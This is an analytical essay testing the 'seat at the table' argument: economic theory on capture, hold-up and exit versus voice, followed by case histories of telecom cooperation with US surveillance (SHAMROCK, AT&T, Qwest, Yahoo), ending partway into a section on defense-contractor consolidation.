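# Does cooperating with a powerful state buy a technology firm lasting influence?

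## The argument and how to test it

The seat-at-the-table argument is that a technology firm that cooperates with a state can shape the state's decisions, while a firm that refuses only loses its place to a less scrupulous one. Executives have used it to defend censorship, military contracts and handovers of customers' data. Google made a version of it in 2006, when it opened a censored search engine in China. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make another when they explain their work for the US military. The argument could be true even though it suits the people who make it, who can use it to present a profitable or unavoidable decision as a responsible one.

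A firm makes a concession to the state when it does or gives up something because the state asked, beyond what it would have chosen for itself. For example, building a censored version of a product is a concession, but selling a ministry the same word processor that everyone else buys is not.

### Three steps and their weak points

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The state will get the technology anyway, if not from this firm then from another.
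2. Officials consult a firm that cooperates and do not consult one that refuses.
3. Consultation changes what officials decide.

There is also a premise that usually goes unspoken, namely that the changes are worth more than the concessions that paid for the seat.

Critics of the first step doubt that a replacement exists. Rival firms may be slower, worse or just as unwilling. A refusal would then delay the state or raise its costs, and a firm that agreed would add to what the state can do. The availability of replacements varies a lot by product, since many companies can store a government's files but very few can make the most advanced chips. The usual objection to the second step is that officials don't need to consult anyone, because they can buy a product and use it as they please, or get a court order. Critics of the third step reply that officials may listen politely and then do what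 they already planned to do.

The first and third steps are also in tension. If a rival could easily take over tomorrow, the state loses little by ignoring the firm's advice, so the firm has no leverage. If the firm is hard to replace, it has leverage, but then its refusal would have mattered too, and "they'll get it anyway" is wrong. A defender can answer that influence does not require leverage. Engineers know where a system fails, and an official who wants a working system will change plans when told about it, without any threat. This seems right when the firm and the state want the same thing and the state lacks information, but it is not much help when the official understands the firm's objection and disagrees with it.

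### What counts as influence

A firm has influence when its cooperation leads the state to make a different decision than it otherwise would have. Access means the meetings, briefings, advisory posts and contracts that may or may not lead to influence. People confuse the two because access is visible, and a chief executive photographed next to a minister looks influential. Profit is separate from both, since a firm can earn a great deal from a ministry without changing the ministry's plans.

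Legal protection is harder to classify. Suppose a legislature shields firms from lawsuits by customers whose messages they gave to the police. The law is a state decision that would not exist if the firms had not cooperated, so on a literal reading it counts as influence. But it only spares the firms the consequences of helping, and the police go on using the messages as before. Defenders of the argument promise some benefit to people other than the firm, so it makes more sense to count such a law as part of what the firms got in return for cooperating.

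Lobbying also needs to be separated from cooperation, though firms often do both at once. A lobbyist offers officials arguments, campaign money or votes, while a cooperating firm offers its product, data or compliance. When a firm does both and then gets the decision it wanted, cooperation explains the result only if lobbying alone would not have been enough. The ideal comparison would be a rival that lobbied just as hard but refused to cooperate, and such rivals are rare.

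### The state's tools and the four questions

The economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the state has one basic resource that even its mightiest citizens lack, "the power to coerce". It can prohibit or compel, and it can take or give money. This power gives the state roughly four tools to use on a technology firm.

The mildest form of state pressure is purchasing. A firm can decline a sale, but where the state is the only buyer (a monopsony), as with combat aircraft, losing the customer can mean losing the business. A US supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, bars the product from those systems. Officials can also delay licences to operate, export or merge without explaining why. Compulsion is a legal order backed by penalties, such as Britain's technical capability notice, a secret order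 requiring a company to keep the ability to help investigators obtain data. Finally, prosecutors can bring tax, competition or privacy cases unrelated to the matter in dispute. The law clearly distinguishes compulsion from a request the firm may decline, but the distinction is often unclear in practice because the official making the request may also sign the licence.

Four questions, put to any particular relationship, test the argument:

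1. What did the firm give?
2. What did it get?
3. Did any state decision change because of it?
4. What happened when the firm said no?

The first two questions can mostly be answered by reading contracts and court records. The third matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it requires a comparison with something that never happened. Good evidence would be a written plan from before the firm spoke up and a different plan from afterwards, with no court ruling, election or newspaper story in between that could explain the change. The fourth question bears on the replacement step. The firm was replaceable if the state promptly bought the same thing elsewhere, but not if officials dropped the plan. If they punished the firm, its earlier cooperation was probably less voluntary than it looked.

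### Voice and exit

Much of the useful theory comes from economists writing around 1970, who disagree about which side ends up with more power. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is often easy and clean, but it tends to remove the people who would have complained most effectively. Voice takes effort, and it works better when the people in charge believe the speaker might leave. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work.

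A firm that cooperates with a state in order to influence it has chosen what Hirschman calls voice. On his account, the firm's influence depends on its outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if the relationship ends. A firm with other customers and markets can risk objecting, while the objections of one that has built its whole business around a single ministry carry less weight because the ministry knows it won't leave.

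Hirschman also observed that officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War seldom resigned. Their colleagues treated them as resident dissenters, listened to their objections and discounted them as predictable. He noted that the worse a policy becomes, the more strongly an insider may feel obliged to stay and prevent something worse. A firm that reasons this way at every stage will never decide to leave.

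### After the money is spent

A party's outside option can also shrink for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrate this with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A press owner installs a machine for a publisher and rents it out at $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying off the machine costs $4,000, so the owner breaks even. Elsewhere the press would be worth only $1,000 a day, and the next most interested local publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner has no better option and accepts, losing almost $2,000 a day compared with the original deal. Without a second publisher, the possible loss rises to $3,000 a day.

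This is called hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. A written contract gives only limited protection, because either side can use the delay of a legal dispute to put pressure on the other. Klein and his co-authors remarked in a footnote that the relevance of hold-up to private investment in politically unstable countries was "painfully obvious".

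Hold-up works in the other direction too. A newspaper that misses a day's printing loses that day's sales, so the press owner could invent a breakdown and ask for more money. In 1919 General Motors promised to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, to reassure Fisher that its investment in stamping machinery was safe. Demand for closed cars then soared, the agreed price of cost plus 17.6 percent came to seem exorbitant, and by 1926 General Motors had bought the rest of Fisher to get out of the arrangement. Ronald Coase, among others, later disputed this history. A government that has built its systems around one company's software depends on that company much as General Motors depended on Fisher. Capture happens when one side depends on the other so much that it can no longer refuse, and it can happen to the agency as easily as to the firm.

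Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), described hold-up by a foreign government. As *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains his reasoning, a multinational starts out strong because it could invest in several countries and has skills the host country lacks, so the host offers good terms. Once the firm builds its mine or plant, the assets become hostages. Local people also learn the business, local competitors appear, and the government sees less benefit in the foreign firm's presence. It raises taxes, adds conditions and, in the extreme case, expropriates. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. After entry, host governments ask, "What have you done for me lately?", as *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) reports from Vernon's last book.

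The pattern fits the nationalisations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s rather well, although even there firms could protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, and its competitor Anaconda, which had not, got nothing. Outside mining and oil, the pattern mostly fails. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study, *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, covered 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the terms they got, but they showed no inherent tendency to lose it over time. In Mexico the government was strongest when car companies wanted to come in, and the companies gained power afterwards as local suppliers and dealers came to rely on them.

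It is unclear which group a technology firm belongs in. Data centres and factories stay where they are, like mines, but new software and chip designs arrive every year. Eden and her colleagues note that a firm can keep its bargain if it keeps supplying something the country cannot get elsewhere. Kobrin's evidence is also limited because he measured bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company still owned. A technology firm could own all of its local business and still censor whatever the government tells it to.

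### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm must spend 150 to enter a market, which it cannot recover, and will then earn 50 a year for five years. Ignoring interest, it earns 250 in total, leaving 100 after the cost of entry, or 20 a year. Before it enters, it will therefore accept concessions that cost it at most 20 a year.

Once the firm has entered, it cannot recover the 150 by leaving. Staying is better than leaving as long as the firm keeps any part of the 50, so the state can raise its demands from 20 to just under 50. A firm that faced such demands from the first year would lose almost 150 overall, even though staying was always the better choice after entry.

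The state holds back because of what it would lose if the firm left anyway, whether out of anger or to protect its reputation in other countries. Suppose the state would at first lose 80 a year in taxes, jobs and a service nobody else provides, and would gain at most 30 by raising its demand. An official should then press only if the chance of departure is below about 27 percent. If a local competitor appears and the loss falls to 20 a year, the official can press even when that chance is as high as 60 percent.

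The firm may have done nothing wrong and given excellent advice, but if officials listened because of the 80, they have less reason to listen now. If one of its original concessions was to share know-how with local partners, the firm has also helped the competitor develop.

### Why a state might keep its word

Few firms would invest abroad or sell specialised equipment to a government if the two sides didn't expect to deal with each other again. Klein and his co-authors argued that the threat of losing future trade enforces most business promises, and that the courts matter far less. A partner stays honest if the present value of future gains from the relationship exceeds what it could get by cheating once.

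Suppose a state gains 30 once by breaking a promise to a firm, and loses 10 in every later year because investors become wary. Whether it keeps the promise depends on how heavily officials discount the future. If they value a loss at 0.9 times the same loss a year earlier, the later losses add up to 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. That is more than 30, so the state keeps its promise. If the factor is 0.5, the losses add up to only 10, and the state breaks it. The state keeps its promise whenever the factor is above 0.75.

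Short terms of office have much the same effect as impatience. Suppose an official discounts at the patient rate of 0.9 but cares only about her years in office. If she has three years left after this one, the losses from breaking the promise come to about 24 and she breaks it, but with four years left they come to about 31 and she keeps it. On these numbers, an official serving a single four-year term would break the promise even in her first year. Career civil servants and political parties have longer horizons, which is one reason a promise from a permanent agency may be worth more than one from the minister in charge of it.

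Klein and his co-authors saw a deeper problem with a known last period. Each side expects cheating at the end, so neither has reason to trust the other in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. One of their remedies is an outside enforcer, such as the government. That works for two companies, but it is awkward when the government is the party tempted to cheat, because much then depends on whether its courts will rule against it. The state must also stand to lose the 10 a year if it breaks its word, and it loses nothing if the firm can't leave and others are waiting to take its place.

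### When the firm wins

Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule that favours an industry is worth a lot to each company in it and costs each voter very little, so the companies organise and the voters don't notice. The companies give the political party votes and resources, such as campaign money. In return they may want a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products or official price-fixing. Stigler thought they usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

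Stigler's evidence was uneven. In the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railway journeys were longer, so trucks threatened the railways less. These three factors together explained about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A similar test on the licensing of barbers, lawyers and other occupations gave results that Stigler said were not robust. He also conceded that politics reduces what the largest firms gain from regulation. Small refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have votes too.

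Later readers have qualified Stigler's thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture", now widely associated with the article, does not appear in it. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight but not as an absolute rule, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that do protect the public can still favour large firms, as when the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective falls hardest on small innovators.

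Firms can plausibly change state decisions, but in Stigler's account they do it by lobbying, with votes and money, and the benefit goes to the industry. A firm that cooperates with a ministry and gets a licensing rule that shuts out its competitors has had this kind of influence. That doesn't show that the firm's presence made the state behave any better towards anyone else.

### What the known cases leave out

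The cases that become public are a skewed sample. An official who drops a plan after a quiet phone call from a supplier may leave no record, while scandals produce leaks, lawsuits and hearings. Refusals are also reported unevenly, because a firm that refuses and loses its contracts makes the news, but a firm that refuses without consequences does not. These gaps make cooperation look less useful, and refusal more dangerous, than they may really be. However, executives and former officials like to take credit for changes, often ones nobody can check, which makes cooperation look more useful.

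We therefore can't tell from such cases how often cooperation brings influence. Because changes of decision so easily stay hidden, a single well-documented one should count for a good deal, and a lack of evidence should normally count for little. A lack of evidence matters more when the files have been opened through declassification, court discovery or an inquiry with the power to demand documents. If those files show that the firm objected and the policy continued, with no sign that the objections had any effect, that is some evidence that the firm lacked influence.

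## Telegraph, telephone and internet companies and US surveillance, 1945 to 2015

American intelligence agencies have depended on the companies that carry people's messages since the Second World War, and outsiders have twice obtained files on this relationship. A Senate investigation opened the first set in 1975 and 1976. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, leaked the second in 2013. Researchers can therefore look for objections that companies made in private, and finding few is some evidence that companies rarely objected.

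### Thirty years of telegrams

SHAMROCK was the codename for a programme in which three telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, gave US intelligence copies of their customers' international telegrams. It ran from August 1945 to May 1975. During the war, military censors had seen all such telegrams by law. When the war ended, the Army wanted to keep reading those of foreign governments, and on 18 August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the companies for continued access.

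The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, later used Army memos to reconstruct the Army's visits to the telegraph companies. An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the programme illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed that day on the same condition as Western Union, and RCA's president was willing on similar terms.

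The Army could get ITT's telegrams only from ITT. The company at first refused to provide them, but the Army overcame the refusal within three days by telling ITT what its competitors were doing.

The companies' own lawyers all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited telegraph staff from disclosing the messages they handled. The executives worried about this law and about the telegraph workers' union, which often reported much smaller breaches. They wanted Attorney General Tom Clark to protect them, but ITT and Western Union were taking part by 1 September and RCA by 9 October, and the committee found no evidence that Clark had given any assurance by then.

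In 1947 the companies asked for assurances again, this time from the President as well. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, met ITT and RCA on 16 December and said he was speaking for President Truman. Church later told a public hearing of the Church Committee that Forrestal had promised the companies they would face no criminal liability or public exposure, at least while that administration was in office. Forrestal warned them that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 he quietly asked Congress to amend section 605 to make the arrangement legal. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but the bill died because support was not unanimous and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, gave the companies assurances again in 1949, and as far as anyone who spoke to the committee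 knew, they never asked for any more.

Everyone who testified agreed that the companies got nothing for cooperating. L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who ran the inquiry, recalls in his memoir *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, told him "none of 'em ever got a nickel for what they did". The companies said they had acted out of patriotism and could find no record of any agreement, and there was apparently never a written one. Snider doubted that they had no documents at all, since the matter had occupied their top managers for at least four years. But the government's files, some of which turned up only in 1976, also contain no sign of payment or favours.

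The companies' choices affected how much the government received, sometimes by increasing it. The Army suggested that RCA's employees pick out the relevant messages and hand them over. The RCA official in charge didn't want company staff involved, so he agreed to provide tapes of all international messages for the Army to sort, which gave the Army more of RCA's customers' telegrams than its own proposal would have. Western Union insisted that its own employees handle the messages and run the microfilm camera, and it ended up supplying only the traffic of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country.

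In the early 1960s RCA and ITT began to store messages on magnetic tape, so the NSA, which had inherited the programme, could search them by computer. It searched for the names of Americans on its watch lists, which from 1967 included antiwar and civil rights activists. In 1973 the FBI alone had more than 600 people and organisations on the lists. The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. None of the companies seems to have known about the watch lists. The two NSA employees who dealt with them said that no company had ever asked what the agency was looking for, so the companies could hardly have improved the programme.

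Western Union eventually ended its arrangement with the NSA, and the committee recorded no retaliation. One executive recalled finding the microfilm machine in about 1965 and demanding that the NSA put its request in writing, after which the machine disappeared. NSA files date the discovery to February 1968, when the courier who collected the film told a company official that he didn't know the basis for the arrangement. Company officials found what was left of the arrangement in 1972 and stopped it.

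One official decision may have depended on the companies' cooperation, although they knew nothing about it. In 1970 the heads of the intelligence agencies discussed letting the FBI take over SHAMROCK to gather more information on domestic unrest. According to Tordella, the NSA did not want to jeopardise its relationship with the companies. But the FBI did not want to run SHAMROCK either, which was probably reason enough to drop the idea.

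### What the assurances were worth

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said that the programme no longer produced much and that the risk of exposure had grown. Once the Church Committee learned about the programme, its members had to decide whether to name the companies.

The Ford administration tried hard to protect the companies. According to a White House memo of 28 October 1975, President Ford allowed an official to testify about the watch lists but rejected any description of SHAMROCK. Ford telephoned senators himself, and Attorney General Edward Levi personally appealed to the committee. Snider had also recommended leaving out the companies' names, because they had meant well and exposure would discourage others from helping. His superior, Frederick Schwarz, thought the companies had owed their customers privacy. The committee voted to publish,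 largely along party lines, and on 6 November Church read the report aloud, including the names. Customers sued, and a House subcommittee questioned the companies' executives very harshly.

Forrestal had promised the companies that they would not be exposed during Truman's administration, and they were not. They kept cooperating for more than twenty years after Truman left office, without the backing of a law or contract. Snider, later the CIA's inspector general, thought relations between the agencies and private companies survived the scandal. Lawyers became more involved, and officials began putting agreements in writing. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

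### AT&T

The telephone company AT&T became the NSA's most productive partner after the government broke up its monopoly in 1984. *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* (2015), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The New York Times that also ran in Scientific American, gives the fullest account. In 1985 AT&T won a contract worth nearly $1 billion to supply the NSA with computers and services, its first big contract as a separate company. The same year, the NSA started Fairview, a surveillance programme with a single corporate partner. No published document connects the contract to Fairview, and AT&T was an obvious bidder for a computer contract. But AT&T had a lot of the agency's money to lose, while the telegraph companies said they did not.

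The leaked files never name the Fairview partner, but ProPublica's *A Trail of Evidence Leading to AT&T's Partnership with the NSA* explains how reporters identified it as AT&T. The 2011 earthquake off Japan cut a Fairview cable, which came back into service on 5 August, the same day as a Pacific cable that AT&T operated. An NSA glossary contained an abbreviation for internet hubs that former employees recognised as AT&T jargon. Several former intelligence officials confirmed the identification.

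AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs, far more than Verizon, a competitor of similar size. It helped the NSA carry out a secret court order to tap the internet line of the United Nations headquarters, an AT&T customer. Years before Verizon, it began providing emails between foreigners that crossed American cables. According to NSA slides made public in 2015, the programme had access to 60 million such emails a day, of which 5 million were left after filtering. From August 2011 AT&T also handed over an estimated 1.1 billion mobile phone call records a day, on top of 700 million records the NSA was already getting under the same court authority.

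According to an NSA newsletter from November 2003, available in The Intercept's *FAIRVIEW and STORMBREW* (2018), Fairview captured several trillion internet records in September 2003 alone, and the NSA selected more than 400 billion of them for processing or storage. These records included details such as who contacted whom, but not the contents of messages. The press article gives 400 billion as the number of records Fairview forwarded in one month of 2003, but the timeline printed below it mistakenly gives 400 million a month.

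The NSA spent $188.9 million in 2011 on Fairview, its programme with AT&T. That was twice what it spent on Stormbrew, a programme that included Verizon. It is unclear how much of the Fairview money went to AT&T.

AT&T said it gives investigators information only under a court order or other mandatory process, except when someone's life is in danger (Costa-Roberts, 2015, *AT&T cooperated extensively with NSA, Snowden documents reveal*). Intelligence officials said the companies had handed over the foreign emails voluntarily, because domestic wiretapping laws do not cover them. Both statements could be true if the practice had changed by 2015.

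According to a 2012 presentation, the partner company often controlled the site and filtered messages before passing them on. The companies filtered to the government's specifications, since the law compelled them to deliver whatever matched the search terms that the NSA had chosen, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reported from a declassified inspector general's report. AT&T did remove the phones' locations from its mobile records, according to emptywheel's *AT&T Pulled Cell Location for Its Mobility Cell Data* (2015), but there is no sign that the company insisted on this limit.

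### Who said yes after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect calls, emails and records without court orders. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Snowden leaked, two companies had already contacted the agency after the attacks of 11 September to ask "what can we do to help?" NSA staff told the companies they approached that taking part was voluntary.

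| Company | What the NSA asked for or could reach | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39 percent of international calls | Agreed in October 2001; supplied calls, emails and records |
| B | 28 percent of international calls | Agreed in October 2001; supplied calls, emails and records |
| C | 14 percent of international calls | Agreed in October 2001; in 2003 asked the Attorney General for a written opinion and an order to comply, and got a letter with both |
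| D | Support from an internet provider | Gave a little email between April and November 2003, then stopped |
| E | Call records, for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics | Chief executive agreed; the general counsel eventually decided against it |
| F | Email | Chief executive reportedly agreed; the company stayed out because of the legal risk |
| G | Unspecified support | Wanted an outside lawyer's opinion; the NSA dropped the request |

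The inspector general did not name any of the companies, but the market shares of A and B match those of AT&T and MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006.

The draft mentions no penalty against D, E, F or G. The NSA went without most of what they had, which it could do because A, B and C gave it access to 81 percent of the calls into and out of the country. General Keith Alexander, who became the agency's director in 2005, believed that losing the relationships with A and B would do irrevocable damage to American signals intelligence. The agency's alternatives to those two companies were therefore very poor, and it would have had good reason to listen if either had pressed it to collect less.

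The companies mostly asked for paperwork, much as their predecessors had in the 1940s. Between October 2001 and December 2006 the NSA sent them 147 letters requesting help, and the first ones stated that the President had authorised the programme with the Attorney General's agreement. Alberto Gonzales, White House counsel and later Attorney General, thought it important for the companies to know of that approval, according to a joint report by several agencies' Offices of Inspector General (2009). In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to approve part of the programme, and the White House counsel signed the authorisation in place of the Attorney General. The NSA told the companies of the change in its next letters, and Companies A, B and C all continued to supply calls.

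### The one change a company brought about

In December 2005 The New York Times revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. One of the providers then told the agency that it was uneasy about supplying call records on the President's authority alone and would prefer a court to compel it. The Justice Department had concluded in 2004 that this part of the programme was legally sound, so the government had no pressing legal reason of its own to seek a court order. The NSA's general counsel, Vito Potenza, told the inspector general that the company had driven the decision to seek one.

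The secret court signed its first order on 24 May 2006. The order gave the NSA essentially the same authority as before, and the agency kept receiving the records without a break. But it limited how many people could look at them and required stricter oversight by the Justice Department, and the court had to renew it about every 90 days.

This is the best evidence of influence in the seventy years. The state changed a decision because a cooperating firm asked it to, and an official in a position to know credited the firm. The change also gave customers slightly better protection, which is the kind of benefit a seat at the table is supposed to bring, though the NSA still received their records. But the provider seems to have been concerned about its own exposure. It spoke up only after a newspaper had made the programme public, so it is hard to separate the company's influence from the newspaper's.

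Government lawyers and judges changed the surveillance much more than the companies did. In March 2004 the Justice Department decided that the bulk collection of internet records was illegal. The President withdrew the authority for it within weeks, and the NSA stopped the collection until the court approved a substitute in July. In January 2007 the court also took over supervision of the interception of calls and emails. The number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000, until Congress loosened the law. The programme needed A's and B's cables at least as much as it needed the approval of these lawyers and judges, who sometimes withheld it.

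### Immunity

After the story broke, customers sued. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, said the company had a secret room at one of its San Francisco sites that held NSA equipment. That year the judge in the main case against AT&T refused to dismiss it. In 2007 the director of national intelligence argued that such lawsuits could bankrupt the companies, which were also lobbying for protection from them.

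In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which protected telecom companies from lawsuits over their help with surveillance. A company could escape a lawsuit if the Attorney General certified to the judge that it had received a written request describing the activity as lawful and authorised by the President. The letters the NSA had sent the companies could now protect them in court. The trial judge dismissed the cases in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2011. In 2015 a judge threw out key parts of another challenge to the internet taps, after the government argued that discussing its telecom partners would reveal state secrets.

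Congress had given the companies the legal cover that Forrestal could not get them in 1948. By the test set out earlier, this is protection rather than influence, because the firms benefited and their customers lost their chance of a remedy. The NSA also gained, since the same law legalised parts of the warrantless programme. The government wanted the law for its own reason, as it needed companies to keep helping.

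Immunity may have reduced what influence the companies had. Where the inspector general gave a company's reason for hesitating after 2001, it was usually legal risk. Company C wanted its letter and Company F stayed out because of liability, and the provider that wanted a court order in 2006 apparently had the same concern. The 2008 law also protects companies that comply with later orders, so they have less to fear from their customers and less reason to question the orders.

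### Qwest

The best-known refusal of the period came from Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, met with the NSA on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He expected to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he said the agency also asked for customers' calling records, and that he refused because handing them over without legal orders would break privacy law. He claimed the NSA retaliated by denying Qwest Groundbreaker and perhaps other work. ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* put the claimed loss at hundreds of millions of dollars.

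Nacchio had a strong reason to make this claim, because prosecutors had charged him with insider trading. According to CBS News, they accused him of selling $52 million of stock in 2001 when he knew from private information that Qwest was having trouble meeting its financial targets. He argued in his defence that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007.

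The government disputed Nacchio's account. The NSA awarded Groundbreaker in July 2001 to a consortium called the Eagle Alliance, and Qwest got some of the business as one of the consortium's more than a dozen "strategic vendors". Law360's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* treated the newly unsealed papers as a refutation, and the lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", as quoted in emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie or Just Misunderstand* (2007).

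emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) pointed out that the government's filing dealt with the contracts and did not deny that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's general counsel considered illegal. The recollection of James Payne, the head of Qwest's government division, who was at the meeting, fits that part of the story. According to a newspaper report reposted as *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*, he remembered Nacchio explaining that Qwest could not do what its general counsel had told it not to do, but might if the agency found a legal way.

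The courts never decided whether the NSA had retaliated. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence. In March 2008 an appeals panel, in an opinion by Judge Michael McConnell, ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness, but it upheld his decision on the classified evidence. The panel reasoned that an insider who knows bad news about a company must not trade on it, even if he also knows good news that he can't disclose. The evidence therefore "could not exonerate" Nacchio even if it proved everything he said (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *So Much for Relying on Valleywag*, 2008). The full appeals court restored the conviction in February 2009, and he went to prison.

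It is likely that the NSA made a request, that Qwest refused it on legal grounds, and that Qwest then got less of Groundbreaker than Nacchio had hoped. The refusal may or may not have been the reason. The timing fits, but companies often lose bids for other reasons, and an agency determined to punish Qwest could probably have kept it out of the winning consortium. Nacchio's insider trading conviction doesn't help answer the question, because he could have been guilty and still been right that the NSA retaliated.

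### Yahoo

Qwest could refuse because the NSA had only made a request, but Yahoo received an order under the Protect America Act. Congress passed this temporary law in August 2007 to let the government make companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The NSA called this collection from internet companies PRISM. Yahoo refused, and argued before the secret court that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

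Yahoo lost its court challenge in April 2008 and did not want to comply while it appealed. The government then asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. It began to comply in May and lost the appeal in August. In January 2009 the appeals judges published a censored version of their ruling that did not name the company. Yahoo could not tell its users about the challenge until after the Snowden leaks.

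When the court unsealed about 1,500 pages of the case in September 2014, The Washington Post reported that officials had used the ruling to convince other companies that such demands were constitutional. Microsoft had joined PRISM in 2007, before the ruling. Google and Facebook followed in 2009, according to the NSA's slides.

Companies that stayed out of court gave up the same kind of data as Yahoo, and nobody has documented any better terms that they got for it. A defender of cooperation could argue that Yahoo's refusal backfired because it gave the government a precedent to use on everyone else, but it at least made judges consider the question. Yahoo's case also shows that the replacement step has little to do with compulsion. No competitor could have supplied Yahoo's mail, so the government needed Yahoo's compliance and had the means to force it.

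### After the leaks

The Snowden leaks led to bigger changes than any cooperating company had. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of call records went beyond what Congress had authorised, and in June Congress voted to end the collection. After that, the records stayed with the phone companies, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request particular ones. The phone companies did little in public to bring this about, although Verizon challenged an order for bulk records in 2014 and lost.

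The internet companies objected more publicly. Several introduced stronger encryption, and Apple's refusals to help the FBI break into its phones became the most famous result. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn sued in the secret court for the right to publish how many intelligence orders they received. In January 2014 the government partly gave way and let them publish the numbers in broad ranges. In this case the companies clearly changed a state decision, by litigating when their customers were angry.

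Resistance also had an effect out of public view. The FBI had been using section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 2001 attacks, to get business records for its own investigations. According to The Intercept's *FBI Says Edward Snowden Is Reason Companies Are Resisting* (2016), the Justice Department's inspector general found that companies had begun to resist these orders and that getting the records sometimes took months. The FBI used the power much less and turned to other means, including overseas surveillance and ordinary criminal procedure, so it probably still got some of the information, but more slowly or awkwardly.

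Yahoo later stopped resisting. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information US intelligence officials wanted. According to the report, Yahoo's executives decided not to fight the order, partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading.

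## Defense contractors and the Pentagon, 1980s to 2026

Unlike the telegraph and telephone companies, which could have operated without the NSA, companies that build fighters, submarines and missiles get much of their income from the Defense Department, and the department can't easily buy these weapons from anyone else. The relationship has lasted for generations, and a handful of companies win most of the big contracts. Cooperation with a state should therefore be most likely to bring lasting influence in this industry.

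There are four main explanations of how defense contractors would gain lasting influence. Few companies can build the weapons. Their engineers have skills that the government lacks. They spread subcontracts over many congressional districts, which gives members of Congress a reason to protect the work. And people move back and forth between the Pentagon and the companies.

### Few sellers

In the 1990s the number of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government and hire subcontractors, fell from 51 to 5. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) takes this figure from a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry. The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

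The government wanted much of this consolidation. In 1993 Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry told executives at a Pentagon dinner that budgets after the Cold War would not support all their companies, and the department then helped pay the costs of mergers. But when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman, the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to stop the deal, and Lockheed gave up in 1998.

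The department counted the American suppliers of each type of weapon:

| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
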